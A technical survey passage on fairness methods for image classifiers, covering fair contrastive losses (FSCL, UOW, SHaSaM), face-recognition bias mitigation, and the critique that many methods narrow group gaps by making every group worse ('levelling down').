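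Each cell now has the same total weight, and among each anchor's positives, each attribute value has the same total weight, regardless of how many positives have it. In effect, $q$ is one half. In the example, the loss averaged over the two attribute values rises from −0.8 to −0.4, twice the increase under FSCL.

If the encoder could satisfy all these comparisons perfectly, it would map every view of a class to the same vector, whatever the sensitive attribute. The representation would then be invariant to the attribute within each class, which suits equalized odds.

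### The 2022 results

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA for 100 epochs with a temperature of 0.1, then a classifier for 10 more. With "attractive" as the target and gender as the attribute, they obtained these averages over three runs, in per cent:

| Method, 2022 | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8 | 79.6 |
| SupCon | 30.5 | 80.5 |
| Gradient reversal | 24.9 | 77.2 |
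| MFD | 7.4 | 78.0 |
| FSCL | 11.5 | 79.1 |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 | 79.1 |

SupCon was the most accurate method and the least fair. Changing the negatives cut its fairness gap by 19 points, and weighting the cells equally cut it by another 5 with no further loss of accuracy. The resulting gap is only 0.9 points smaller than that of MFD, the distillation method of Jung and colleagues, and each of these two gaps varied by 0.3 or 0.4 points between runs.

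FSCL+ had the smallest gap among the main comparison methods in all nine combinations of target and sensitive attribute, but its advantage varied a lot. With "attractive" as the target and age as the attribute, the gap fell only from 16.8 points under ordinary training to 12.4. With "big nose" as the target and gender as the attribute, the gap fell from 17.6 points to 4.7, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.9%. MFD reduced the "big nose" gap to 7.3 points, but its accuracy of 78.0% was hardly better than always answering "no", since 76% of the training images lack the label.

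The appendix also compares FSCL+ with Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst cell. With early stopping, Group DRO had a gap of 4.0 points on "attractive" and gender, smaller than that of FSCL+, but its accuracy was 74.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights and the adjustment for small cells, its gap was 8.0 points and its accuracy was 77.1%. Someone who cares mainly about the gap could reasonably prefer the early-stopped model to FSCL+.

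Park and colleagues also checked how equal cell weights affect the vectors themselves. They split the test faces into eight cells by attractiveness, gender and age, and measured how similar the vectors were within each cell. The spread of this similarity across cells fell from 0.084 with FSCL to 0.038 with FSCL+. Their evidence that the encoder removes gender information is weaker. It is a two-dimensional plot of 50 images per cell in which the classes separate and the genders mix, but a probe could still find gender in the full vectors.

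Combining FSCL+ with other methods gave mixed results. Synthetic training images, made to break the link between gender and attractiveness, lowered the gap from 6.5 to 4.2 points. Gradient reversal alongside the contrastive loss raised it to 9.0. When the researchers unfroze the encoder in the second stage and trained it with cross-entropy and gradient reversal, the gap rose to 20.5 points, about the same as for SupCon trained the same way. Further training can evidently erase the benefit, which matters because developers often fine-tune an encoder before using it.

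Park and colleagues used UTKFace to test stronger bias, with gender as the target and whether a person is white as the sensitive attribute. They built training sets of 10,000 faces in which white men outnumbered white women by 2, 3 or 4 to 1, with the ratio reversed for everyone else, and tested on balanced sets of 2,400. FSCL+ had the smallest gap at each ratio, and its lead over the other methods grew with the imbalance, while its accuracy stayed close to SupCon's. Results were similar with age as the sensitive attribute.

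In a separate experiment on cats and dogs, the training set had five black cats for every white one and five white dogs for every black one. This is the only one of the paper's datasets that fully meets the theorem's conditions. FSCL and FSCL+ removed the colour bias better than the alternatives, and accuracy on the balanced test set rose.

### What each batch must contain

FSCL needs at least one permitted negative for every anchor, which is an image from another class with the anchor's attribute value. If the batch has none, the denominator is an empty sum, whose logarithm is undefined, so the program has to skip the anchor. FSCL+ also needs a positive for each attribute value. The second view of the anchor's own image guarantees a positive from the anchor's group, but the batch may not contain one from the other group.

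Random batches often don't meet these needs. In the hardest of the nine CelebA settings, the sensitive attribute combines gender and age, and the smallest cell holds the 1,719 men labelled attractive but not young, about 1% of the training set. A random batch of 128 images has none of them 26% of the time. Men labelled neither attractive nor young, who number 23,096 in the training set, then have no negatives, so about 14% of the anchors drop out. Another 35% of batches contain exactly one man from the smallest cell, and the two views of his photograph are the only negatives for the men labelled neither attractive nor young. FSCL+ also gives those two views, as anchors, the same combined weight as all the anchors in any other cell. FSCL+ had its largest CelebA gap in this setting, 17.0 points, and missing cells may be one reason.

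A cell missing from a batch does more harm with FSCL than in ordinary training, because its absence changes or removes comparisons for other cells, besides contributing nothing to that step. Larger batches help, and so does drawing a fixed number of images from every cell, though the latter carries the usual risk of memorisation. If a cell has no training images at all, no batch can supply the comparison, so the encoder never has to separate the classes within that group.

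### Training with few attribute labels

Attribute labels are often scarce, so Park and colleagues hid most of the gender labels in CelebA and tried two ways of coping. One was to apply FSCL+ to the labelled images and SupCon to the rest. The other was to train a classifier on the labelled images and use its guesses, called pseudo-labels, for the others. These are the equalized odds gaps for "attractive":

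| Images with a gender label | SupCon on the rest | Pseudo-labels on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| 1 in 4 | 18.7 | 13.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 23.4 | 18.8 |

With 5% of the labels (about 8,100 images), pseudo-labels gave a gap of 18.8 points and an accuracy of 78.5%. SupCon with gradient reversal used all the labels but did worse, with a gap of 21.0 points and an accuracy of 76.6%.

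The increase from 6.5 to 12.8 points when half the labels are missing is surprisingly large. Networks can recognise gender in these photographs almost perfectly, so pseudo-labels from a classifier trained on 80,000 faces should contain few errors. Perhaps those errors fall mostly in the small cells, where a few wrong labels change the comparisons most.

Ramachandran and Rattani (2024), in *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, use no manual labels. They use CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, to predict 40 facial attributes for each image, and apply SupCon to each attribute in turn. Because they don't know who belongs to which group, their fairness rule focuses on the images with the highest losses. A second stage adjusts each training image's weight to lower the highest losses on a small set of images that CLIP labelled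 with confidence. Ramachandran and Rattani report better results than earlier self-supervised methods on FairFace and CelebA. They acknowledge that if CLIP mislabels one group more often, the network can inherit its errors.

### Matching each group to one target

Class labels can be missing too, for instance when developers want one encoder for many later tasks. Park and colleagues offer a version of FSCL for this case. Its only positive is the other view of the same image, and its denominator covers all images with the anchor's attribute value. With "attractive" as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, it had a gap of 14.8 points and an accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 29.4 points and 75.7% for ordinary contrastive learning without labels.

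Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, explain what this label-free loss does. Write $i'$ for the other view of image $i$. For one anchor, the loss separates into two terms:

$$-\,\frac{z_i \cdot z_{i'}}{\tau} \;+\; \log \sum_{a:\, s_a = s_i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}$$

The first term brings the two views of an image together. The second term is large when many images from the anchor's own group are close to the anchor, so lowering this term spreads each group over the unit sphere. If every group spreads evenly over the whole sphere, the result is overall invariance.

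Their own method, Unbiased Open World (UOW), makes that goal explicit. Let $p_s$ be the distribution of vectors in group $s$, $p$ the distribution over all images, and $q$ a fixed target, such as the even spread over the sphere or a Gaussian bell curve. The loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{views}} + \rho\,\Big[(1-\kappa)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s} D(p_s, q) + \kappa\, D(p, q)\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{views}}$ measures how far apart the views of the same image lie, $K$ is the number of groups, and $D$ is a distance between distributions, in the face experiments MMD. The weights $\rho$ and $\kappa$ lie between 0 and 1. Label-free FSCL is the special case with $\kappa = 0$, a different distance, and a value of $\rho$ that follows from the temperature. The proof doesn't extend to the supervised FSCL, whose negatives also depend on the class.

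UOW has a weaker batch requirement than FSCL because it needs images from each group rather than each cell. Groups with fewer than two images in the batch drop out of the sum over groups but still count in the last term. That term made a large difference in a test with synthetic engravings, where each group had only two training signatures. A retrieval score was 7.5% without the term and 90.7% with $\kappa = 0.25$, though each figure comes from a single run.

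On CelebA, Nicollier and colleagues started from an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and used gender as the attribute. Each entry gives the equalized odds gap and then accuracy, in per cent:

| Method, 2026 | Attractive | Big nose |
|---|---|---|
| Only all images together matched to the sphere | 31.4 / 80.1 | 27.0 / 82.2 |
| Label-free FSCL | 20.4 / 80.4 | 19.1 / 82.3 |
| UOW, Gaussian target | 12.0 / 77.6 | 4.0 / 81.9 |
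| UOW, sphere target | 6.5 / 75.7 | 3.6 / 81.5 |
| FSCL+, which also uses class labels | 16.6 / 82.5 | 12.4 / 83.6 |

UOW closed most of the gap on "big nose" and lost less than a point of accuracy, but on "attractive" the sphere version lost 4.4 points. The gap for FSCL+ was 10 points larger than in 2022, and its accuracy was 3.4 points higher. The pretrained encoder and the new training settings may explain these differences.

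On Waterbirds, where the background is the sensitive attribute, UOW reduced the gap from 52.6 to 8.1 points and raised accuracy from 73.4% to 78.3%.

UOW aims for overall invariance, which conflicts with equalized odds here because 68% of the women and 28% of the men in CelebA's training set are labeled "attractive". If the encoder were exactly invariant, a classifier with 76% accuracy that errs about equally often on both classes would have an equalized odds gap of roughly 20 points. The gap would also be reversed, with men more likely than women to be called attractive among faces with the same label. The measured gap of 6.5 points suggests that the encoder is still well short of invariance. As invariance improves, the gap should shrink to zero and then grow in the other direction.

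Invariance was also incomplete on a simpler dataset. Nicollier and colleagues used handwritten digits on backgrounds of two colours. After training with UOW, a probe identified the background colour 74% of the time, compared with 100% without UOW and 50% by guessing.

Handling two attributes at once was harder. With "attractive" as the target, these are the equalized odds gaps for gender, for age, and for the four combinations of the two:

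| Groups matched to the target | Gender | Age | Combinations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 80.1 |
| Gender only | 6.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 75.9 |
| Gender and age separately | 26.1 | 15.7 | 22.9 | 77.7 |
| All four combinations | 13.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 75.2 |

Matching combinations of age and gender worked better than matching the two attributes separately. But across the four combinations, it did no better than matching on gender alone. It reduced the gap for age and increased the gap for gender.

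When the encoder was trained from random initial weights, its gap rose from 3.2 points after 49 epochs to 31.7 points after 200, while its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.8%. Nicollier and colleagues suggest that the projection head may be responsible. The loss acts on the head's output, but later classifiers use the encoder's output, so the head can learn to filter out gender while the encoder keeps it. FSCL has the same arrangement. Stopping early avoids the problem but means measuring the gap during training, which requires images with both class and attribute labels.

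### Mining hard samples

FSCL takes whatever images a batch happens to contain. Majee and Iyer (2026), in *SHASAM*, choose them instead. Each step of their method, SHaSaM, picks a class and an attribute value at random and then selects 48 images:

1. It takes 16 anchors from that cell, chosen to be as varied as possible.
2. It takes 16 hard positives, which have the same class and another attribute value, and look least like the anchors to the current encoder.
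3. It takes 16 hard negatives, which have another class and the same attribute value, and look most like the anchors.

Finding the best set of 16 would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations, so the program adds one image at a time, always the one that raises the selection score most. The scores are submodular, meaning that an image adds less to a large set than to a small one. For such scores, this method reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

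The loss also differs from FSCL. For each image $i$ in the batch, with $S$ for cosine similarity, the better-performing version adds up

$$\max\Big(0,\; \min\big(\max_{a} S_{ia},\, \max_{n} S_{in}\big) - \max_{p} S_{ip}\Big)$$

where $a$, $n$ and $p$ run over the anchors, hard negatives and hard positives. An anchor has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its term reduces to the similarity of its nearest hard negative minus that of its nearest hard positive, or zero if that is negative. If these are 0.7 and 0.5, the anchor adds 0.2 to the loss. Encoding the attribute would make the negatives more similar to the anchor and the positives less so, which raises the loss, as with FSCL.

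This design guarantees every comparison that FSCL needs, as long as the cells exist in the pool the program selects from. To save time, the pool is a random fifth of the training set, redrawn each epoch.

Majee and Iyer separated the effects of the selection rule and the loss on CelebA, with "attractive" as the target and gender as the attribute:

| Images chosen | Loss | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
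|---|---|---|---|
| At random | SupCon | 30.5 | 80.5 |
| By mining | SupCon | 24.6 | 81.5 |
| At random | FSCL+ | 6.5 | 79.1 |
| By mining | FSCL+ | 5.9 | 79.0 |
| At random | SHaSaM | 5.7 | 80.3 |
| By mining | SHaSaM | 5.6 | 81.3 |

Mining alone left most of SupCon's gap, so the loss matters far more for fairness than the choice of images. With the new loss, mining improved accuracy by a point but hardly changed the gap. The total reduction from FSCL+ is 0.9 points, not much more than the variation between runs.

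Majee and Iyer mark their FSCL+ results as a re-implementation, but the gaps, accuracies and standard deviations match those in Park and colleagues' 2022 paper to the last decimal, so they probably come from that paper. If so, part of SHaSaM's advantage in accuracy could come from newer training settings.

Selecting only eight images of each kind raised the gap to 7.0 points, and selecting 24 was no better than selecting 16. SHaSaM needs about 20 to 40 epochs, compared with 100 for FSCL, but choosing the images makes each step slower.

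### Face recognition

A face recognition system accepts two photographs as showing the same person when the similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold. It makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, add SupCon to ArcFace, a standard loss that pulls each photograph's vector towards a central point for that person. Each person is a class, and each batch includes same-person pairs from all four ethnic groups. They tried three sets of negatives: everyone else in the batch, other people of the anchor's group, and the ten people of that group who look most like the anchor.

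Restricting the negatives to the anchor's ethnicity removes the reward for encoding ethnicity but, unlike in FSCL, adds no penalty. All photographs of one person have the same ethnicity label, so the positives always share the anchor's ethnicity. If the negatives share it too, encoding ethnicity raises every similarity equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The restriction is meant to separate people within a group who resemble each other, since those pairs are most likely to cause false matches.

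The researchers set one threshold for everyone and measured how unequally false matches fell on the four groups, from 0 (equal rates) to 1 (all in one group). These are the results on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), after training on balanced data, for a smaller and then a larger network:

| Training loss | Same-person pairs accepted | Inequality of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 74.1% / 75.4% | 0.637 / 0.879 |
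| With all negatives | 76.1% / 77.4% | 0.697 / 0.758 |
| With same-group negatives | 76.9% / 77.0% | 0.819 / 0.819 |
| With the ten hardest same-group negatives | 74.7% / 75.8% | 0.577 / 0.637 |

All three versions accepted more same-person pairs than ArcFace, but only the version with the hardest negatives reduced the inequality of false matches on both networks. The version with same-group negatives increased that inequality on the smaller network.

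The inequality figures are based on very few errors. Each figure is almost exactly an odd number divided by 33, as it would be if eleven false matches were spread over four equal groups. If so, the improvement from 0.637 to 0.577 on the smaller network amounts to a single false match occurring in a different group. The hardest negatives also lowered inequality on a second test set, Balanced Faces in the Wild, from 0.641 to 0.344 on the larger network but only from 0.440 to 0.418 on the smaller one.

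The results for rejected same-person pairs are more reliable, because about a quarter of same-person pairs are rejected. On the same scale, ArcFace had an inequality on RFW of 0.135 with the smaller network and 0.157 with the larger one. Linghu and colleagues reduced this to 0.115–0.119 with the smaller network and 0.126–0.136 with the larger one, depending on the negatives. An earlier method, MixFairFace, had even lower inequality in their tests, at 0.086 and 0.116.

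## When a gap closes because every group does worse

Suppose an ordinary network classifies 94% of images correctly in one group and 88% in another. Two fairness methods then produce two more networks:

| Network | Accuracy, group 0 | Accuracy, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| Rebalanced | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Degraded | 86% | 85% | 1 point |

The degraded network has the smallest gap, but it makes more mistakes than the ordinary network in both groups. Only the rebalanced network serves group 1 better than the ordinary network does. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that most fairness methods for image networks resemble the degraded case. Papers tend to report only overall accuracy and a gap, which makes this hard to see. When both fall, readers assume that the better-served group lost accuracy so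 that the other could gain.

### Noise, bias and variance

Their argument starts from a standard way of splitting up a classifier's errors. Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a fresh sample of images, and giving all these networks one new image. The most common answer is called the main prediction. The expected error on that image then has three parts:

- Noise is disagreement in the labels themselves, which no classifier can avoid.
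- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error of the main prediction.
- Variance is how often a single network departs from the main prediction.

Let $N_s$, $B_s$ and $V_s$ be the averages of these parts over group $s$, with weights that make the sum exact. The gap in error rates between two groups is

$$\big|(N_0 + B_0 + V_0) - (N_1 + B_1 + V_1)\big|$$

A simple model trained on tabular data can't fit every example, so most of its error comes from noise and bias. Both show up as errors on the training data, and equalising those errors across groups usually equalises them on new data too.

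Deep image networks differ in two ways. Most image datasets have one label per image, so the data contain no disagreement and $N_s$ is zero. The network also fits its training images almost perfectly, and Zietlow and colleagues take this to mean that $B_s$ is close to zero. That leaves

$$\big|V_0 - V_1\big|$$

The ordinary network in the opening example could have error rates of 0% in both groups on the training images, but 6% and 12% on new images. A constraint on the training gap would then already be satisfied, so it couldn't affect the gap on new images.

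The claim about bias is too strong, because a network can fit every training image and still be systematically wrong about new ones. For example, the blond-hair network of Sagawa and colleagues misclassified 58.9% of the test images in its worst cell. With two classes and no noise, at most half of the retrained networks can be wrong about an image when the main prediction is right. If 58.9% is typical of retrained networks, the main prediction must be wrong for at least 18% of the cell, since $0.18 \times 100\% + 0.82 \times 50\% = 59\%$. The practical conclusion still holds, because constraints on the training set can't detect this kind of error either. But more images drawn in the same way may not fix the error, because the network has learned a shortcut that most of those images support.

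### Fairness through added errors

Methods that never use held-out data still show smaller gaps on test images. Zietlow and colleagues explain this by noting that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds without being accurate. One that always answers "yes" satisfies equalized odds perfectly because its true and false positive rates are 100% in every group. So does one that answers "yes" at random 30% of the time, since both rates are 30% in every group.

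*OxEnsemble* (2025) makes the same point about constant classifiers on imbalanced data. On the two skin-lesion datasets, a classifier that always predicts "benign" would have about 86% accuracy and an equal opportunity gap of zero.

A network can also move part of the way towards random answers. Suppose a coin toss replaces a fraction $\rho$ of its predictions. Each group's true positive rate becomes

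$$(1-\rho)\,\text{TPR}_s + \rho/2$$

The term $\rho/2$ is the same for both groups, so the gap shrinks by the fraction $\rho$. With two classes, the same holds for false positive rates and accuracies. If coin tosses replace a quarter of the ordinary network's answers, its accuracies fall from 94% and 88% to 83% and 78.5%, and the gap falls from 6 points to 4.5. The coin tosses narrow the gap without using group labels, so anything that makes predictions noisier can look like a fairness method. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients from penalties, unsuitable synthetic images and early stopping may all have this effect.

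### When the argument doesn't apply

If a dataset keeps several conflicting labels for each image, the network can't match them all, so some training errors remain. These errors may differ between groups, and a constraint can act on them. Errors also remain if training stops early or a strong penalty on large weights keeps the network from fitting every image. Group DRO regained its effect on CelebA in this way. Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, leaves some training error too, but Zietlow and colleagues note that this error stays much lower than the error on new images.

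The argument also applies only to fairness criteria that a perfect classifier satisfies. A perfect classifier violates demographic parity when base rates differ between groups, so a network that fits its training labels can still have a large parity gap on the training set.

Results on tabular data fit this account. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tabular tasks and found that they mostly moved benefits from one group to another. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22% to 88% of the tasks, while the advantaged group's fell substantially in 25% to 63%. But part of the contrast with images may come from the choice of measure, because a method can raise a group's true positive rate and still lower its accuracy.

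### The CelebA experiments

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven published methods on CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They averaged the results over 13 targets, such as eyeglasses and smiling, that earlier researchers had judged to have equally reliable labels for men and women. The methods use different networks and image sizes, so each has its own baseline. Each entry gives the baseline and then the method, in per cent:

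| Method, 2022 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Lower true positive rate | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 91.8 → 91.5 | 89.5 → 89.1 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| One output per class and gender | 91.8 → 91.8 | 89.5 → 89.4 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Separate classifier for each gender | 91.8 → 91.2 | 89.5 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversary with confusion loss | 91.8 → 90.9 | 89.5 → 88.1 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
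| Synthetic images to balance the data | 92.5 → 92.1 | 90.1 → 89.9 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the gap | 92.5 → 91.1 | 90.1 → 87.9 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Fair Mixup | 92.7 → 88.5 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

All seven methods lowered worst-group accuracy, and six also lowered the equal opportunity gap, one by only 0.1 points. The clearest example is Fair Mixup, which penalises changes in the output along paths that blend images from two groups. It more than halved the gap, but the true positive rate fell from 80.9% to 47.9% in one group and from 72.9% to 44.3% in the other. Penalising the gap had a similar effect. When Zietlow and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty, worst-group accuracy fell as the gap shrank, so the result isn't due to a single badly chosen weight.

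The results are less uniform than their summary suggests. Four of the seven methods lowered the worse-served group's accuracy by less than 0.7 points. Reweighting and separate classifiers both raised that group's true positive rate, which is the rate that equal opportunity compares. Reweighting lowered the other group's rate, while separate classifiers raised it too.

In Zietlow and colleagues' table, the worse-served group often loses more accuracy than the better-served group, although they write that the better-served group loses more. For example, the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.04 points for the better-served group and 2.3 points for the worse-served group. This widened the accuracy gap from 4.3 points to 6.6, while the equal opportunity gap fell by 8.8 points.

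### Adding varied images for the worst group

If variance causes most of the gap, more varied training images should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated such images with a method called adaptive g-SMOTE. It uses a GAN, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, which can also turn a photograph into a vector and back.

1. After each training step, find the group with the lowest accuracy on a held-out set.
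2. Take images from that group and, for each one, find several with similar vectors and the same class.
3. Pick random points between these vectors, turn them into new images and give them the shared class label.
4. Add the new images to an extended training set, and draw each later batch from either the original set or the extended one.

Adding synthetic images for a chosen group raised worst-group accuracy on the 13 targets from 90.1% to 90.4%, and adding them for every group also gave 90.4%. Both versions widened the equal opportunity gap, from 12.5 points to 14.3 and 15.1, and lowered the worst true positive rate. Someone judging by the gap alone would reject both versions, and a hospital concerned about missed cases might also reject them because of the lower true positive rate.

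The GAN isn't essential. Without augmentation, worst-group accuracy was 89.2%. Synthetic images raised it to 89.6%, while RandAugment, a standard set of random distortions, raised it to 90.2%. Using both gave 90.3%.

The choice of which cells to augment mattered more when the method compared the four cells formed by class and gender. With the full training set and 32 targets, accuracy on the worst cell was 61.7% under ordinary training, 61.8% with synthetic images for every cell and 68.1% with the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule also cut the equal opportunity gap from 22.0 points to 12.3. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so here the worst cell's gain came with lower accuracy in other cells.

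### Constraints that overfit

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had already tested whether fairness constraints carry over to new images. In one experiment they fine-tuned a large network on CheXpert, a set of about 223,000 chest X-rays, to detect five conditions. They added penalties meant to equalise results for men and women. These are the differences in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions:

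| Penalty | Training images | Test images | Test images, with the penalty computed on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.047 | – |
| Equal losses | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.054 |

Even without a penalty, the network had almost no gap on the training images, as the variance argument predicts. Most of the penalties made the test gap larger. But the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them from women. If 20 of those women have a condition, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as most of the gaps in the table. On a validation set of about 45,000 images, the gap was 0.007 without a penalty and between 0.005 and 0.011 with the penalties computed on training images. The experiment is good evidence that a small training gap doesn't predict the test gap, but weak evidence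 that penalties widen the test gap.

The penalty that equalises losses even raised the average test AUC for both sexes, from 0.816 to 0.847 for men and from 0.781 to 0.843 for women. Validation AUC also rose for both, but by less. AUC on the training images fell, so the penalty probably limited overfitting. For one condition, however, the differences between age groups grew as the gap between the sexes shrank. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

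Their second experiment used face recognition on CelebA. The network trained on photographs of 9,177 people and then had to match photographs of 1,000 others. These are the results for a ResNet-18 with a penalty on the difference in loss between men and women:

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, men / women | Test accuracy, men / women | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% / 94.7% | 93.2% / 88.6% | 4.6 |
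| 0.5 | 79.7% / 80.2% | 93.4% / 89.1% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 32.8% / 34.1% | 90.9% / 86.9% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0% / 0% | 7.1% / 5.9% | 1.2 |

The network with the smallest gap recognises fewer than one person in ten. With a penalty weight of 0.5, both sexes did slightly better than under ordinary training, but the penalty closed the gap on the training data and only a little of the gap on the test data.

Adversarial training had a similar but less extreme effect. Cherepanova and colleagues used a larger network and trained an added module to make men's features look female to a gender classifier. The accuracy gap fell from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy also fell, from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. When they altered women's features instead, the gap grew to 8.4 points.

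Surprisingly, a method designed to harm the better-served group did better. The researchers labelled 30% of the men's training photographs with another man's name. On the smaller network, men's accuracy fell by 0.8 points and women's rose by 0.8. When they mislabelled half of the men's photographs, men's accuracy fell by 3.2 points and women's rose by 0.1, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because men did worse.

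### Measuring the gap on held-out images

Cherepanova and colleagues tried to remedy this by measuring the gap on images that the network hadn't fitted. This mostly failed, but they let the penalty's gradient change every weight in the network, which turned the held-out images into a second training set.

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) use the held-out images more sparingly. They train the network on one dataset and adjust the multiplier according to the gap on another, so the second dataset determines only one number per constraint instead of millions of weights.

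In one version, the multipliers come from a finite list, and each leads to one network that depends only on the training data. Checking the constraint then amounts to testing a finite list of networks. For a list of $K$ networks and $n$ held-out images, a standard bound on the error in every measured rate, with 95% confidence, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 networks, the bound is 10 points for 500 images and 3.3 points for 5,000. It depends heavily on the number of images from the relevant cell but not on the size of the network.

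The full guarantee also assumes that the network's losses on training images are close to its losses on new ones. A network that memorises its training set breaks this assumption. The multiplier can rise in response to the held-out gap, but it multiplies a training gap that is already near zero, so raising it has little effect. Like adaptive sampling, held-out multipliers therefore need early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights.

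Another option is to fit even fewer parameters. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes applying the fairness constraint only to the last layer of a trained network. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses validation data to fit only a decision threshold for each group. On three tabular tasks, models built with the Fairlearn toolkit had an equal opportunity gap of zero on training data but 7.5 to 11.8 points on test data. OxonFair's test gaps were 1.1 to 3.3 points, and its accuracy matched Fairlearn's on two tasks and was 2 points lower on the third.

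For image networks, Delaney and colleagues add a second output that predicts the group $s$, and subtract a multiple of it from the class score. Both outputs are linear functions of the same representation, so they can be merged into one. The finished network doesn't need $s$ as an input, although it infers $s$ from the image.

Accurate measurement doesn't prevent levelling down if the target is still equality. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports tests in which setting thresholds for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst subgroup, and by a similar amount in every other subgroup.

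### Targets that a worse classifier can't meet

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their accuracy on the worst-served group and collecting more data from that group. They warn against using the worst true positive rate alone, since a classifier that labels every image positive gets a perfect score. Training on the worst group's loss, as Group DRO does, removes the incentive to close a gap by lowering accuracy for every group, but it doesn't guarantee better results on new images. When Cherepanova and colleagues tried it on faces, test accuracy rose by 0.1 points for men and 0.5 for women.

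A stricter rule, which Tan and colleagues call fairness without harm, requires every group's error to be no higher than under ordinary training. In the opening example, this rules out the degraded network, but also the rebalanced one, which does two points worse on group 0. The rule is also hard to check on small groups. Even if a new network is exactly as good as the old one in both groups, random variation will make it look worse in at least one of them about three quarters of the time.

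*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) uses a measure between these two. It ranks the groups from worst to best under the baseline and, starting from the worst, counts how many improve before the first one that doesn't. If the worst two of four groups improve and the third gets worse, the score is 2/4, whatever happens to the fourth. If the worst group gets worse, the score is zero.

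The problem also arises outside image recognition. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta could meet the fairness targets in a legal settlement while showing ads for opportunities to fewer people, because the settlement didn't require the number of people who saw them to stay the same.

### The case against levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is rarely justifiable. They use the term only for losses that are not necessary for another group to gain. By this definition, the rebalanced network levels down only if group 1 could have reached 90% without any loss to group 0.

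Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first flag more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, until the false alarms become unacceptable. The developer could then close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low, but this would leave more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patient.

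Standard methods tend to take that last step because recall (the true positive rate) can be equal across groups at any level, and developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that equalizes it. If recall is 80% in one group and 60% in the other, moving both to around 70% changes only the model's least confident predictions. Raising the second group to 80% reduces accuracy more because it means flagging people whose predicted risk is fairly low.

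Mittelstadt and colleagues also object that levelling down can express contempt for the people it is supposed to help. Their historical example is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971. No resident had a public pool to use after the closure, and the exclusion of Black residents continued in another form.

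Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group, such as a recall of at least 80%. Lowering a group's rate never helps to meet a floor. They demonstrated this on census records by raising the rate of positive predictions for women to that of men while leaving the men's rate unchanged. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, and the results were measured on the training data. A floor on recall also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model could otherwise meet the floor by flagging everyone.

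### The case for equality

Some philosophers hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it helps nobody. Most of them also care about welfare, so a smaller gap counts in a model's favour but can outweigh only a limited amount of harm. They might prefer the rebalanced network even if it is somewhat less accurate overall, and still reject the degraded one.

The case for equality is stronger when people compete for something scarce. If a model helps to fill 100 university places, admitting more people from one group means admitting fewer from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an entrenched advantage can be justified in such cases. This reasoning doesn't apply to cancer screening, because detecting one patient's cancer doesn't prevent another's from being detected.

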